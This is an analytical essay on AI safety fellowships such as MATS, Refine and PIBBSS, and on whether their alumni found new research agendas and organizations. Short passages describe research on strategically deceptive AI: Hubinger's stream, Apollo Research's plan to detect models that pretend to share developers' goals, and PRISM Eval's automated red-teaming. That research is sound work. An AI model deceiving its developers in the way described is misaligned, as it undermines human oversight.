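No program has published the comparison needed to separate these effects. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs in the audit had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. In a MATS survey answered by 46% of alumni, 78% of respondents thought they "possibly" or "probably" would not have published their work without the program. This suggests that MATS helps people publish, but their papers could be on the mentor's agenda or a new one. 30% of respondents also said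 they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters reasonably suspects that people this motivated might have entered the field anyway.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed, and checking who works on AI safety 18 months later. Researchers could also check who in these groups was working on a new question. The comparison would be difficult at MATS, because each mentor has a different standard and few applicants fall close to any one cutoff. New agendas are also rare enough that a study would probably need applicants from several programs over several years. The results would mostly describe borderline applicants, who may respond to a fellowship quite differently from the few with exceptional ideas.

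The available data on alumni concern their careers. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. Of these alumni, 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 6.9% for MATS alone. Around 80% seemed to still be working in AI safety, but Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition. The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay's published analysis doesn't cover what alumni research.

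MATS reports a similar figure, with 80% of its pre-2025 alumni working on AI safety, and says that 10% have founded an organization in the field. Neither number shows whether those people still work on their mentor's agenda, another established one, or something new.

Researchers could find out much of this from published papers. They could compare fellows' publications with their mentors', as the study of life scientists did, but two papers can use similar words while disagreeing about the problem. Experts would therefore need to read a sample and decide whether each paper extends the mentor's question, applies the mentor's methods to a different one, or does neither. Researchers could start with alumni of the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, since most of them have had at least three years to change direction.

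## What new organizations and agendas have alumni of mentor-led fellowships started?

The organizations alumni have started are the easiest place to look for new research directions until someone compares alumni's papers with their mentors'. The best-documented cases come from MATS.

### How many founders?

In its autumn 2025 call for applicants, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. In its summer 2026 call, MATS gave the figure as around 10% of alumni, without a cutoff date or the word "active". Kidd, raising money for MATS, described the same 10% as having founded "AI safety orgs or teams", a looser standard that could include someone who started a safety team inside a large company.

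All three versions count people, not organizations. MATS had trained 446 people by January 2026, about 180 of them in the two cohorts that finished in 2025. That leaves roughly 270 earlier alumni, and 10% of them would be about 27 founders. The number of organizations is probably lower, because some alumni founded organizations together.

At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, mentors judged that 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization within a year. They thought 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference. These are opinions about ability, and many people who could start an organization sensibly take a job instead.

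MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security. In an earlier survey, from early to mid-2024, MATS contacted alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78%, close to the later figure.

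The true share of alumni working in alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't respond worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field presumably had less reason to answer, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

Nobody assigns independent researchers a problem, but they still have reasons to work on problems related to other people's research. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick, tractable ones, especially those that built on what others were doing. The respondent didn't want to write up a result that would get some upvotes on LessWrong and then be forgotten.

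About a fifth of respondents reported some other important outcome, and several of these had started organizations to pursue a specific research agenda.

### Timaeus

Timaeus is the clearest case of a MATS fellow leaving a mentor's agenda for a new one, although the new agenda was mostly someone else's idea. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how neural networks acquire their abilities.

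Jesse Hoogland, who has a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company, joined Evan Hubinger's MATS stream on deceptive AI in the winter of 2022–23 and stayed for the extension phase. During the program he wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post that used singular learning theory to explain why networks do well on data they have never seen. In it he thanked Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London.

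Murfet was trained in algebraic geometry. After seeing the Go program AlphaGo and early research on how models improve with scale, he looked for a way to study deep learning with the mathematics he knew. He opened Watanabe's book, thought its theory couldn't possibly be true, put it away and later came back to it. Then Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that he missed the first email and, when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, answered that he didn't think the theory was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and sketched how the theory might explain the stages in which structure forms inside a network.

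The central idea is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a simplified form, a Bayesian learner prefers the region of possible networks with the lowest free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error in that region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the networks there. Suppose one region has an error of 0.50 and a learning coefficient of 10, while another has an error of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. With 5,000 examples, the learner favors the simpler region. Beyond about 9,000, the second region's lower error outweighs its extra complexity, and the learner jumps to it, a change researchers call a phase transition.

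Murfet, Hoogland and their colleagues hoped that many important structures in a network form in jumps like this. If so, researchers could watch for them during training and perhaps step in before a model becomes deceptive. They called this approach developmental interpretability, by analogy with the biology of embryos. They developed it around the time of a summit in Berkeley in June and July 2023, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online.

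*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the post in which they published the agenda that July, also lists ways it could fail. Phase transitions might be too rare to explain much, or so common that nobody could tell which ones matter. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the transitions might be too isolated from one another to explain the network as a whole. The team gave itself six months to check the basic assumptions. In a later comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist who has mentored for MATS, called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment but doubted that phase transitions should be at its center. Kosoy also pointed out that the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, which is not how people train neural networks.

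The participants consistently credit Murfet with the agenda. When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, it wrote that Murfet had established the agenda it was contributing to. Hoogland, by then its executive director, told Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that Murfet "really put forth this agenda". In its first funding proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, the team credited Murfet with the original plan, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first explaining the theory's value to alignment researchers.

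Hoogland still played a large part by writing about the theory, helping organize the conferences, raising money and running the organization. Filan remembers Hoogland telling him about a "weird math theory" at a conference, and by some point in 2023 it seemed to be all anyone was talking about. In MATS's terms, Hoogland was at least as much an Amplifier as a Connector. An agenda may need both roles, since without Hoogland's work Murfet's plan could have stayed within a small group of mathematicians.

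Hubinger's influence is easier to see in the support he gave than in the research. He mentored Hoogland while Hoogland worked on a theory from outside the stream, and later advised Timaeus. He and Ryan Kidd were among the main funders of its first grant, of $142,000. The new agenda also kept part of the stream's purpose, since one of its intended uses was detecting deception. A mentor-led fellowship can therefore leave a fellow room to change direction, at least if the mentor is willing to allow it.

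The agenda has since employed several people for several years. By 2024 Murfet's group was concentrating on the theory while Timaeus ran experiments. In one of them, Hoogland and colleagues measured the learning coefficient separately for different parts of small language models. This helped them find a previously unknown circuit, a set of parts working together, that seems necessary for tasks such as closing nested brackets in the right order. Other researchers adopted the method, including Nina Panickssery, another of Hubinger's MATS fellows.

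Timaeus grew from four people to eight by early 2025, when it reported about $2.5 million in funding for the year. Murfet left a tenured job to direct its research. Timaeus no longer operates as a separate project. In June 2026, its leaders and researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

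That is impressive growth from a six-month project, but the funding shows only that funders are confident, and the research has not yet been shown to work at the largest scale. Resolution's founders wrote that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had affected how deep learning works at the frontier. The founders also don't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, which might have ruled out Hoogland himself in 2022, and they worry that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers.

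### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn was in Hubinger's stream the same winter. He had done a PhD in machine learning, and at MATS he published several posts on mechanistic interpretability, including work on double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. He went on to lead Apollo Research, a London organization with a much broader aim.

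Apollo Research launched in 2023 to detect strategic deception, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The founders considered such deception a crucial step in many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

One was to test how models behave. Testing directly for deception is difficult and could be dangerous, so Apollo planned to test for its components separately. A model that deceives strategically needs goals, the ability to reason about how to achieve them, and some awareness of its own situation. Researchers can test for each of these even in a model that can't yet deceive strategically.

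The other direction was interpretability, because the founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test of behavior alone. They were trying a new method and an existing approach to superposition, which is when a network represents more features than it has neurons. They hoped eventually to combine evidence from behavioral tests and interpretability to audit AI companies' most advanced models.

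This agenda seems to have been partly inherited and partly new. Deception was the subject of Hubinger's stream and became Apollo's central concern. But Hobbhahn's posts from the program were not a plan for an auditing organization, and several other founders brought their own research. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy. ARC Evals (now METR) was already testing models for dangerous abilities. Apollo's founders distinguished their "narrow and deep" approach from ARC's broader one and planned to do more fundamental research on interpretability.

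Apollo started with eight researchers and engineers, unusually many for a new organization. The founders expected this to work because many of them had worked together before and all agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. They estimated they needed another $1.4 million for the first year. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended slightly more than that (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023).

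Apollo Research is still operating. In a more recent recruitment post, it said it works directly with frontier AI companies while choosing its own research agenda and deciding what to publish.

### Other organizations

The other organizations vary a lot, and some were never meant to pursue a research agenda.

Thomas Larsen changed direction the most. He studied under John Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and then under Nate Soares, and continued his MATS work at MIRI. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety policy, and has since moved to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. He first continued a mentor's work, as defenders of the mentor-led model recommend, but then went into advocacy instead of starting an original line of technical research.

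Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs with a seed grant. ARM Fund's *Seed funding for a new AI interpretability research organization* describes a plan to automate interpretability with a single system that would work on many kinds of models. Rumbelow hoped that commercial uses would pay for long-term research. Interpretability was a popular research area, but few researchers at the time were trying to turn it into a general-purpose product. Rumbelow and Hoogland both returned to MATS as mentors in the winter of 2023–24.

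In autumn 2025, MATS listed Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs and Atla among its alumni's active start-ups. A few months later, it added Simplex, which works on alignment theory, to its examples. Resolution's founders said in June 2026 that Simplex was expanding.

MATS also features other founders on its website. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi tested GPT-4 for METR before the model's release, then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system that automatically searches for ways to make models misbehave. Feuillade-Montixi is now starting another company, WeaveMind. Kay Kozaronek works on AI Safety Connect, a new organization that brings diplomats together with people from AI safety. Its work may be valuable, but it has little to do with whether fellows develop new research agendas.

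### Carried on, adapted or replaced?

Founders who carry on a mentor's agenda pursue the same questions with similar methods. Those who adapt it keep the central concern but change the question or the methods, and those who replace it take their main questions and methods from elsewhere. The eight organizations below are the seven that MATS named in its calls for applicants, plus Larsen's.

| Organization | Relation to the mentor's agenda | Latest known status |
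|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Replaced, mostly by Murfet's agenda | Staff joined Resolution in June 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Adapted | Operating in London |
| Center for AI Policy | Replaced by policy advocacy | Founder now works elsewhere |
| Leap Labs | Unclear | Active in autumn 2025 |
| Simplex | Unclear | Expanding in June 2026 |
| Theorem | Unclear | Active in autumn 2025 |
| Workshop Labs | Unclear | Active in autumn 2025 |
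| Atla | Unclear | Active in autumn 2025 |

In total, two replaced a mentor's agenda, one adapted it, none clearly carried it on, and five are unclear, so the number that replaced one could be anywhere from two to seven. Even the clear cases involve some judgment. Someone who thinks deception is too broad to count as an agenda could say that Apollo replaced Hubinger's, and someone who gives more weight to the purpose of the research could call Timaeus an adaptation.

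The eight are also a poor sample because MATS chose most of them as examples of success, and they cover only some of its roughly 27 alumni founders. MATS would be unlikely to include an organization that closed after a year when advertising its next cohort.

No founder clearly carried on a mentor's agenda, which isn't surprising, because someone who wants to do that can usually work with the mentor. Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in the summer of 2022 and co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with lead author Hubinger. Treutlein now stress-tests alignment methods at Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. One respondent to the 2024 survey was pausing a PhD to join Hubinger's team there. Founders are thus mostly people who wanted to do something their mentors' organizations didn't offer, so they aren't typical alumni.

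Only two of the eight organizations, Timaeus and Apollo, clearly led to a sustained research agenda different from the mentor's. Timaeus's agenda is newer in its methods, but an outside mathematician proposed it. Apollo's is closer to existing work, but its founders seem to have formulated more of it themselves. So zero, one or two of these could count as new agendas that originated with a MATS alumnus, depending on how much of the idea has to be the alumnus's own. Some of the five unclear organizations could add to that count.

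### New research without a new organization

Some alumni have instead taken ideas from MATS into universities, where they could grow into research agendas. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to build it around an idea from the MATS extension phase. Another was continuing their MATS research as a graduate student at Oxford.

The research MATS features most prominently raises the same question of credit as Timaeus. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, addressed superposition. The team trained a second, simpler network to break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features were easier to interpret than those from other methods, and they let the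 team locate more precisely what caused a particular behavior.

The method was useful to other interpretability researchers, but interpretability already had an agenda and superposition was a known obstacle. Sharkey was also an experienced researcher and a MATS mentor. Readers can't tell from the order of authors who had which idea, and in a close collaboration the participants may not know either. A fellowship can help open a line of research even if no one can name a single originator.

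### What founders credit to the program

Hobbhahn says Apollo "almost certainly" would not have happened without MATS, because founders need to know and trust one another. At MATS, people could get to know one another and follow one another's work without committing to anything. They could then choose co-founders on much better evidence than a few conversations at a conference would provide.

This gives the other fellows more credit than the mentor. Other founders' accounts differ in emphasis:

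- Hoogland calls MATS the turning point that set him up as a technical researcher, and praises the in-person program for bringing newcomers into the field.
- Larsen says he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He had been studying a mathematical theory because he liked math, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.
- Kozaronek credits MATS with teaching research engineering, communication and fundraising, and with encouraging an entrepreneurial attitude.
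- Feuillade-Montixi, who has no academic background, mentions mentoring and feeling listened to.

MATS chose to publish these statements, so they are bound to be favorable. They still show what founders find worth mentioning, and none of these founders names a mentor's research idea as the main benefit.

Across the surveys, fellows generally valued each other at least as much as their mentors. In 2024, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, 72% said the same of mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator. Kidd has written that fellows with earlier experience in AI safety generally found MATS much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. A program that wants more new organizations might therefore benefit from giving fellows more time together, whoever supplies their projects.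 MATS has since added a track for founders.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey about what they thought MATS had done for them. Of the listed benefits, 32 people chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded in its summary that connections and résumés dominated and that alumni named skills less often, but skill was the most common choice. The counts suggest that mentors help alumni partly by vouching for them, though most respondents weren't founders, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part.

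### Would these things have happened anyway?

Founders who say their organization wouldn't exist without MATS may well be right, but the research might have happened anyway. Apollo's founders were already interested in deception and interpretability, and some of them would probably have worked on these topics elsewhere. MATS may have brought together eight people who would otherwise have been scattered across several teams. That could matter a great deal, but it's different from prompting a new idea.

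The claim about Apollo also appears as an anonymous answer in the 2024 survey. That answer probably came from Hobbhahn or a close colleague, so it adds little to his public statement.

MATS's contribution to Timaeus is harder to isolate. Murfet was already studying singular learning theory in Melbourne, and Gietelink Oldenziel persuaded him to consider alignment. But Hoogland took up the subject during MATS, and MATS itself says this led him to help organize the conferences from which the agenda emerged. In the 2024 survey, someone who had organized two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment said that "probably no version" would have happened without MATS. The same person also ticked the boxes for MATS having sped up the outcome by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers can't all be true of a single event, though they might describe the two conferences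 separately.

In its 2023 funding proposal, the team made the stronger claim that the agenda and its impact would not exist without them. This is plausible, since few people then knew both singular learning theory and alignment, but grant applicants have an incentive to say so. The team was also crediting all four of its members, and Timaeus's launch announcement identifies only one of them as a MATS alumnus.

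A fellowship can also take people away from something better. When asked about negative effects, one MATS alumnus said they would probably not have gone into technical research without the program, and was less than 70% sure that the change was good. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and left feeling that they had no place in the field. Many others reported none. MATS has no comparison group, and surveys have no record of the ideas people abandoned to join a mentor's project.

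## What happened when Refine asked participants for their own agendas?

Adam Shimi set up Refine so that newcomers could develop their own ideas instead of having to adopt a mentor's. He meant it for conceptual researchers, who try to work out what the alignment problem consists of and what a solution could look like. When he invited applications in April 2022, he knew of no program that helped such people become independent and build original agendas. AI Safety Camp and MATS mostly put newcomers to work on established directions, a model he called the "accelerated PhD". He included the 2022 camp in this criticism, although he had helped organize it.

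That July, he wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that none of the existing approaches looked to him like a full solution. He expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", ideas that don't solve the problem but give other researchers something to build on, and he wanted far more people to try very different approaches.

### What kept newcomers from original work

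Shimi thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", his term for assumptions about what kind of problem alignment is. For example, someone who has learned to think of alignment as catching deception in a trained network may never consider an approach that doesn't start from trained networks.

Shimi also thought many people were put off by requirements that didn't exist. Candidates and program organizers often believed that a conceptual researcher had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He argued that a few key ideas mattered more than complete knowledge, and that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic math and philosophy.

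People who went ahead on their own then had trouble getting feedback. Even established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum, the site where many of them publish, and newcomers usually didn't know anyone to ask. Without feedback, they struggled to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant.

Feedback is hard to give without passing on assumptions, because the people best able to judge an idea usually have an agenda of their own. Shimi's solution was a "generalist" mentor, who understands the problem well and can see both value and flaws in almost any approach. Shimi was the only such mentor at Refine.

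### The five participants

Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep trying new things when their plans fail. His second priority was access to unusual ideas, and his third was an understanding of alignment.

He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. Linsefors had come up with the plan for AI Safety Camp almost five years earlier, so Refine did not test what complete beginners can do.

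The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London. Shimi had offered applicants about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing.

### What they did each week

Before the program, participants were to read posts by five established researchers, including Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger. Shimi planned to spend the first week on the history and philosophy of science and the second on the epistemology of alignment, or how researchers can come to know anything about a problem like this one. For the remaining ten weeks, participants would repeat the same cycle:

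1. The participant came up with an idea and explored it.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed its assumptions, its limits, and what was interesting about it even if it was wrong.
3. If they could see how to take the idea further, the participant worked on the questions that the discussion had raised.
4. If they couldn't, or if the idea turned out to be irrelevant or a low priority, the participant wrote it up and started on something else.

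Participants would finish with a final write-up and get help applying for grants or jobs. Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Hubinger and Wentworth) had agreed to look at the output of at least some participants. All but Kumar were also among Shimi's examples of the kind of researcher he hoped to produce. Participants were therefore supposed to come up with something radically different and then interest people who already had successful approaches. Doing both was possible, but participants had a reason not to stray too far from those researchers' approaches.

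The introduction seems to have been shorter than planned. Participants had their first "blog post day" on August 12, after a week of reading, discussion and exercises on epistemology. Shimi wrote in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* (2022) that the next one followed participants' first week of research on their own ideas. In April he had planned to spend a month discussing models of alignment before this stage, and in July he had planned two weeks. He discussed some of the material planned for the second week with participants, but they apparently started on their own ideas after one week.

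By mid-September, he was mostly pushing them to generate and improve ideas, and he planned to work in October on making the results clear to others. One participant was trying out a research-support role and didn't write a post, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022). That was almost certainly Linsefors, since the other four published something that day.

In *Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022), Gietelink Oldenziel said he wrote more by writing short notes instead of full posts, lowering his expectations, and being around people who seemed excited to read his work. He found Conjecture's office very different from home, where he was the only person interested in alignment. In the month he wrote the post, his notes covered subjects including a rule for sizing bets, why people need mental breaks, and why mathematical research resembles designing a game. Refine had helped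 him write down his ideas, but they did not yet form an agenda.

### None out of five

Shimi published his assessment a few weeks after the program ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He had wanted to produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he judged that none of the five had reached that target:

- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were fairly close to established approaches.
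- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping the field grow instead of doing research.
- One felt a need for more skills before working directly on alignment.

Shimi didn't give names, though the field-builder was probably Linsefors.

Producing a new agenda in three months was a very demanding target. Ryan Kidd later suggested at least a year for a Connector. In his call for applicants, Shimi had set an easier goal, for each participant to settle on a research bet that was worth funding and could be investigated over the following six months. Refine had failed to produce new agendas by November 2022, but it did somewhat better on this easier goal. Two participants had at least come close to it, and a third might have been on the way.

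Participants also published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. Counting posts from the first days of November, Bricman wrote nine, Chin seven, Leake six, Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linsefors one. The posts ranged from proposals for supervising AI systems to a newcomer's guide to the field. Shimi reported that every participant had become more productive, either at writing or at improving ideas, and had met many other researchers. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend the program and had found it more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

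Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Some participants were already working in alignment before they arrived, which weakens this evidence. Shimi acknowledged this in a footnote and added that other researchers had given negative feedback. He gave the positive comments extra weight because people in the field are usually critical. That is reasonable up to a point, but he didn't say how many comments of each kind he received or what the critics objected to.

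### What Shimi thought went wrong

Shimi blamed the result on a "lack of optimization", meaning he had not designed the program closely enough around its goal. He first pointed to recruitment. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supplied much of the early interest in AI safety, so his applicants resembled one another in many ways. Linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply, and he thought reaching such people would have taken much more targeted effort.

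Shimi also thought he should have selected much more strictly for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most of the five participants did well on these, but each had at least one to improve. His original priorities had covered resourcefulness and unusual ideas, but not readiness to start on alignment immediately.

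The third problem was the program itself. For most of his time with participants, Shimi gave feedback on their ideas and discussed two concepts of his own. He came to think they should first have built a detailed model of why alignment is hard. They could have done this by looking for holes in existing models, surveying current research, and writing out how their own work was supposed to reduce the risk. He could then have spent less effort translating their ideas into terms relevant to alignment. Shimi didn't mention the shortened introduction, but it fits this diagnosis.

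These remedies partly conflict. A sociologist is more likely to bring an unfamiliar idea, but is less likely to want to start on conceptual alignment right away and would need more teaching first. Introducing participants to current research early could also pass on the assumptions Refine was meant to avoid. Asking them to attack each model as they learn it might help, since they would see several sets of assumptions and the weaknesses of each.

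Shimi didn't consider whether having a single generalist mentor was part of the problem. He had no agenda to recruit for, but he chose the participants, taught them his own concepts and decided with them which ideas to drop. A participant who disagreed with him about what makes an idea relevant had no other mentor to consult. Refine had only one mentor and one cohort, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

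### Were new agendas the right target?

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new research directions. He now thought that the hard part of solving alignment is finding out what needs to be done and what kind of person could do it, and that such a program leaves those questions to the next generation. He thought this could be sensible if dangerous AI were a long way off, or if he had no plan of his own. But his epistemology team at Conjecture was working on these questions, and he thought almost nobody else was.

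This is a good reason for Shimi to have stopped running Refine, but a weaker reason for others not to try. He thought he was worse at field-building than nearly all the field-builders he knew, and that he could share his ideas without running a program. Someone who was good at field-building and had no promising research plan could accept all of this and still decide to run such a program. The objection to leaving hard questions to newcomers would also apply to MATS, which Shimi was glad to see growing.

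In July he had written that if Refine didn't work, Conjecture would learn from the failure and try other ways of diversifying research. In November he announced that he planned no further cohorts for the foreseeable future. He preferred his own research, and he said that doing Refine properly would take more effort and that MATS was doing well at increasing the number of conceptual researchers.

### Could MATS take over from Refine?

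In the comments on *What I Learned Running Refine*, one reader questioned whether MATS was much of a substitute for Refine. The reader said that MATS matched each participant with a mentor and didn't emphasize radically different agendas, though some mentors might encourage them. According to the reader, MATS had also recruited almost entirely from the same communities as Refine, and seemed to favor people with existing work or connections in AI safety. The reader thought this preference made sense for most programs, because earlier work and endorsements are useful signals, but not for one looking for unusual ideas, and asked whether there was now a gap for a second Refine.

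Shimi answered that he had shared some of his material with the MATS organizers, including a basic reading list in the history of science. He expected them to teach participants about productive mistakes and how messy scientific progress usually is, and he hoped this would slightly counter mentors' influence. MATS also seemed to give participants a broader view of the field than their own mentor's. The main thing he didn't expect MATS to provide was outreach to very different kinds of people, which he thought PIBBSS had a reasonable chance of managing.

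He added that the gap had narrowed. When he first thought of Refine, people outside the United States had no program they could attend in person, and no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. He believed MATS and PIBBSS were now fixing both problems.

In hindsight, Shimi was too optimistic about MATS, which kept some conceptual streams but moved towards empirical research. The change may already have begun, since a participant in the 2021–22 pilot commented that it had been more open-ended than later cohorts. The participant had found the open-endedness helpful, but hadn't decided whether the change was good or bad.

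Another reader asked whether MATS or similar programs had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they had produced, but Shimi didn't know of any. Refine's result of none out of five therefore had no comparison, and five people are too few to give a reliable success rate anyway.

### What the participants did next

Within a year of the program's end, two of the five had helped start research organizations. Leake came closest to Shimi's target. In April 2023, Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a nonprofit of the same name in Europe, built mainly around Leake's own agenda. Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and wrote that several promising researchers intended to join full-time.

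Orthogonal planned to specify a goal mathematically that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Its best candidate for the goal was QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Roughly, the AI would work out what a person would have answered if someone had given them a different question at some moment in the past. The goal would depend on those answers, so nobody would have to list everything people value.

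One difficulty is specifying, inside a mathematical description of the whole world, which piece of data is the question. Orthogonal calls this the "blob location problem" and covers it in several posts collected in *The QACI alignment plan*. Julia Persson helped Leake turn the proposal into mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, so at least one other person worked on the agenda in detail, though a full research agenda needs more than that.

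Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, which launched in October 2023, and handled its strategy and outreach. More recently, this Refine graduate has helped announce conferences, courses and fellowships by Iliad, a nonprofit for foundational alignment research that also incubates research organizations and a journal. Iliad's summer 2026 fellowship emphasized individual research under a mentor, according to its *Announcement*, so it was closer to the model Refine was a reaction to.

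Shimi had asked for agendas that were both radically different and the participant's own, and each of these two met about half of that request. Leake's agenda was original in its details but belonged to agent foundations, an established area, and Leake largely shared MIRI's view of the risk. Timaeus brought unfamiliar mathematics into alignment but followed Daniel Murfet's plan. Judged strictly, neither adds to Refine's successes, though a more generous judge could count Leake as one out of five. Linsefors, Chin and Bricman may have done later work that would also count.

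The participants' later careers suggest that November 2022 was too early for a final verdict on Refine. Leake announced Orthogonal about six months after the program ended, and Timaeus launched six months after that. A program meant to produce new agendas should probably review its results again after two or three years.

Refine's share of the credit is harder to judge. Gietelink Oldenziel's work with Timaeus grew out of his contact with Murfet, and the launch announcement doesn't mention his time at Refine. Leake published two posts about "goal-programs" around the first blog post day, after participants had spent a week reading about epistemology but before they began the weeks of research on their own ideas. These posts look like early steps towards Orthogonal's agenda, so Refine probably gave Leake time and feedback to develop an existing idea.

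## What have later programs for new agendas tried and produced?

Refine closed after one cohort, but other organizers kept looking for ways to start new agendas. PIBBSS ran its first fellowship the same summer as Refine and still runs the program. It later added longer positions for independent researchers, and in early 2026 it held a residency with Iliad, a nonprofit for foundational alignment research. AFFINE held its seminar that spring.

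| Program | Participants | Length | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2022–24 | 20, 18 and 12 | 3 months | Apply knowledge from another field to AI safety, usually with a mentor |
| PIBBSS affiliates, from 2024 | 6 at first | 6 months or more | Develop a new research direction |
| Moonshot Alignment Program, 2025 | Unknown | 5 weeks | Choose a vetted direction in a small team and test an approach |
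| PIBBSS–Iliad residency, 2026 | Unknown | 6 weeks | Write a research proposal for funders |
| AFFINE seminar, 2026 | 30 | 1 month | Understand hard parts of the alignment problem and teach them to others |

### Scientists from other fields

PIBBSS originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann and a co-founder, TJ, started it in 2021 because they thought people who study brains, animal groups or economies might know things about intelligent behavior that AI researchers don't. The organizers took 20 of the 121 applicants for the first fellowship. About five came from philosophy and most of the others from neuroscience, physics and biology. Six had barely encountered the subject of AI risk before, so the program began with a six-week reading group.

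In their retrospective on the 2022 fellowship, the organizers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programs. When a reader asked why they hadn't linked to any of this research, they replied that much of it was still unpublished and that they left publishing decisions to fellows and mentors. They thought the fellowship's main weakness was perhaps that it had produced too little work that other people could read. They partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows with university careers tended to aim for a paper when a quick forum post would have got the idea discussed sooner.

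Some subjects were easier to connect to alignment than others. Just over half of the projects dealt with general questions about agency, complex systems or minds, and about half of those gained momentum. Fellows had more trouble applying other sciences to present-day machine learning. A biologist who knows natural selection well, for example, must first work out how closely it resembles neural network training, because nobody has yet done so exactly. Most fellows who managed to apply their science this way already knew some machine learning.

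For 2023 the organizers introduced the three progress reports and a closing symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. They also recruited people with roughly three more years of research experience. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that infer a community's rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them. Ammann and Nešić were considerably more excited about this research than about the first year's, and thought letting a few fellows work without a mentor had essentially worked. But they wrote within a year of the program, too soon to know whether anyone else would take up these questions.

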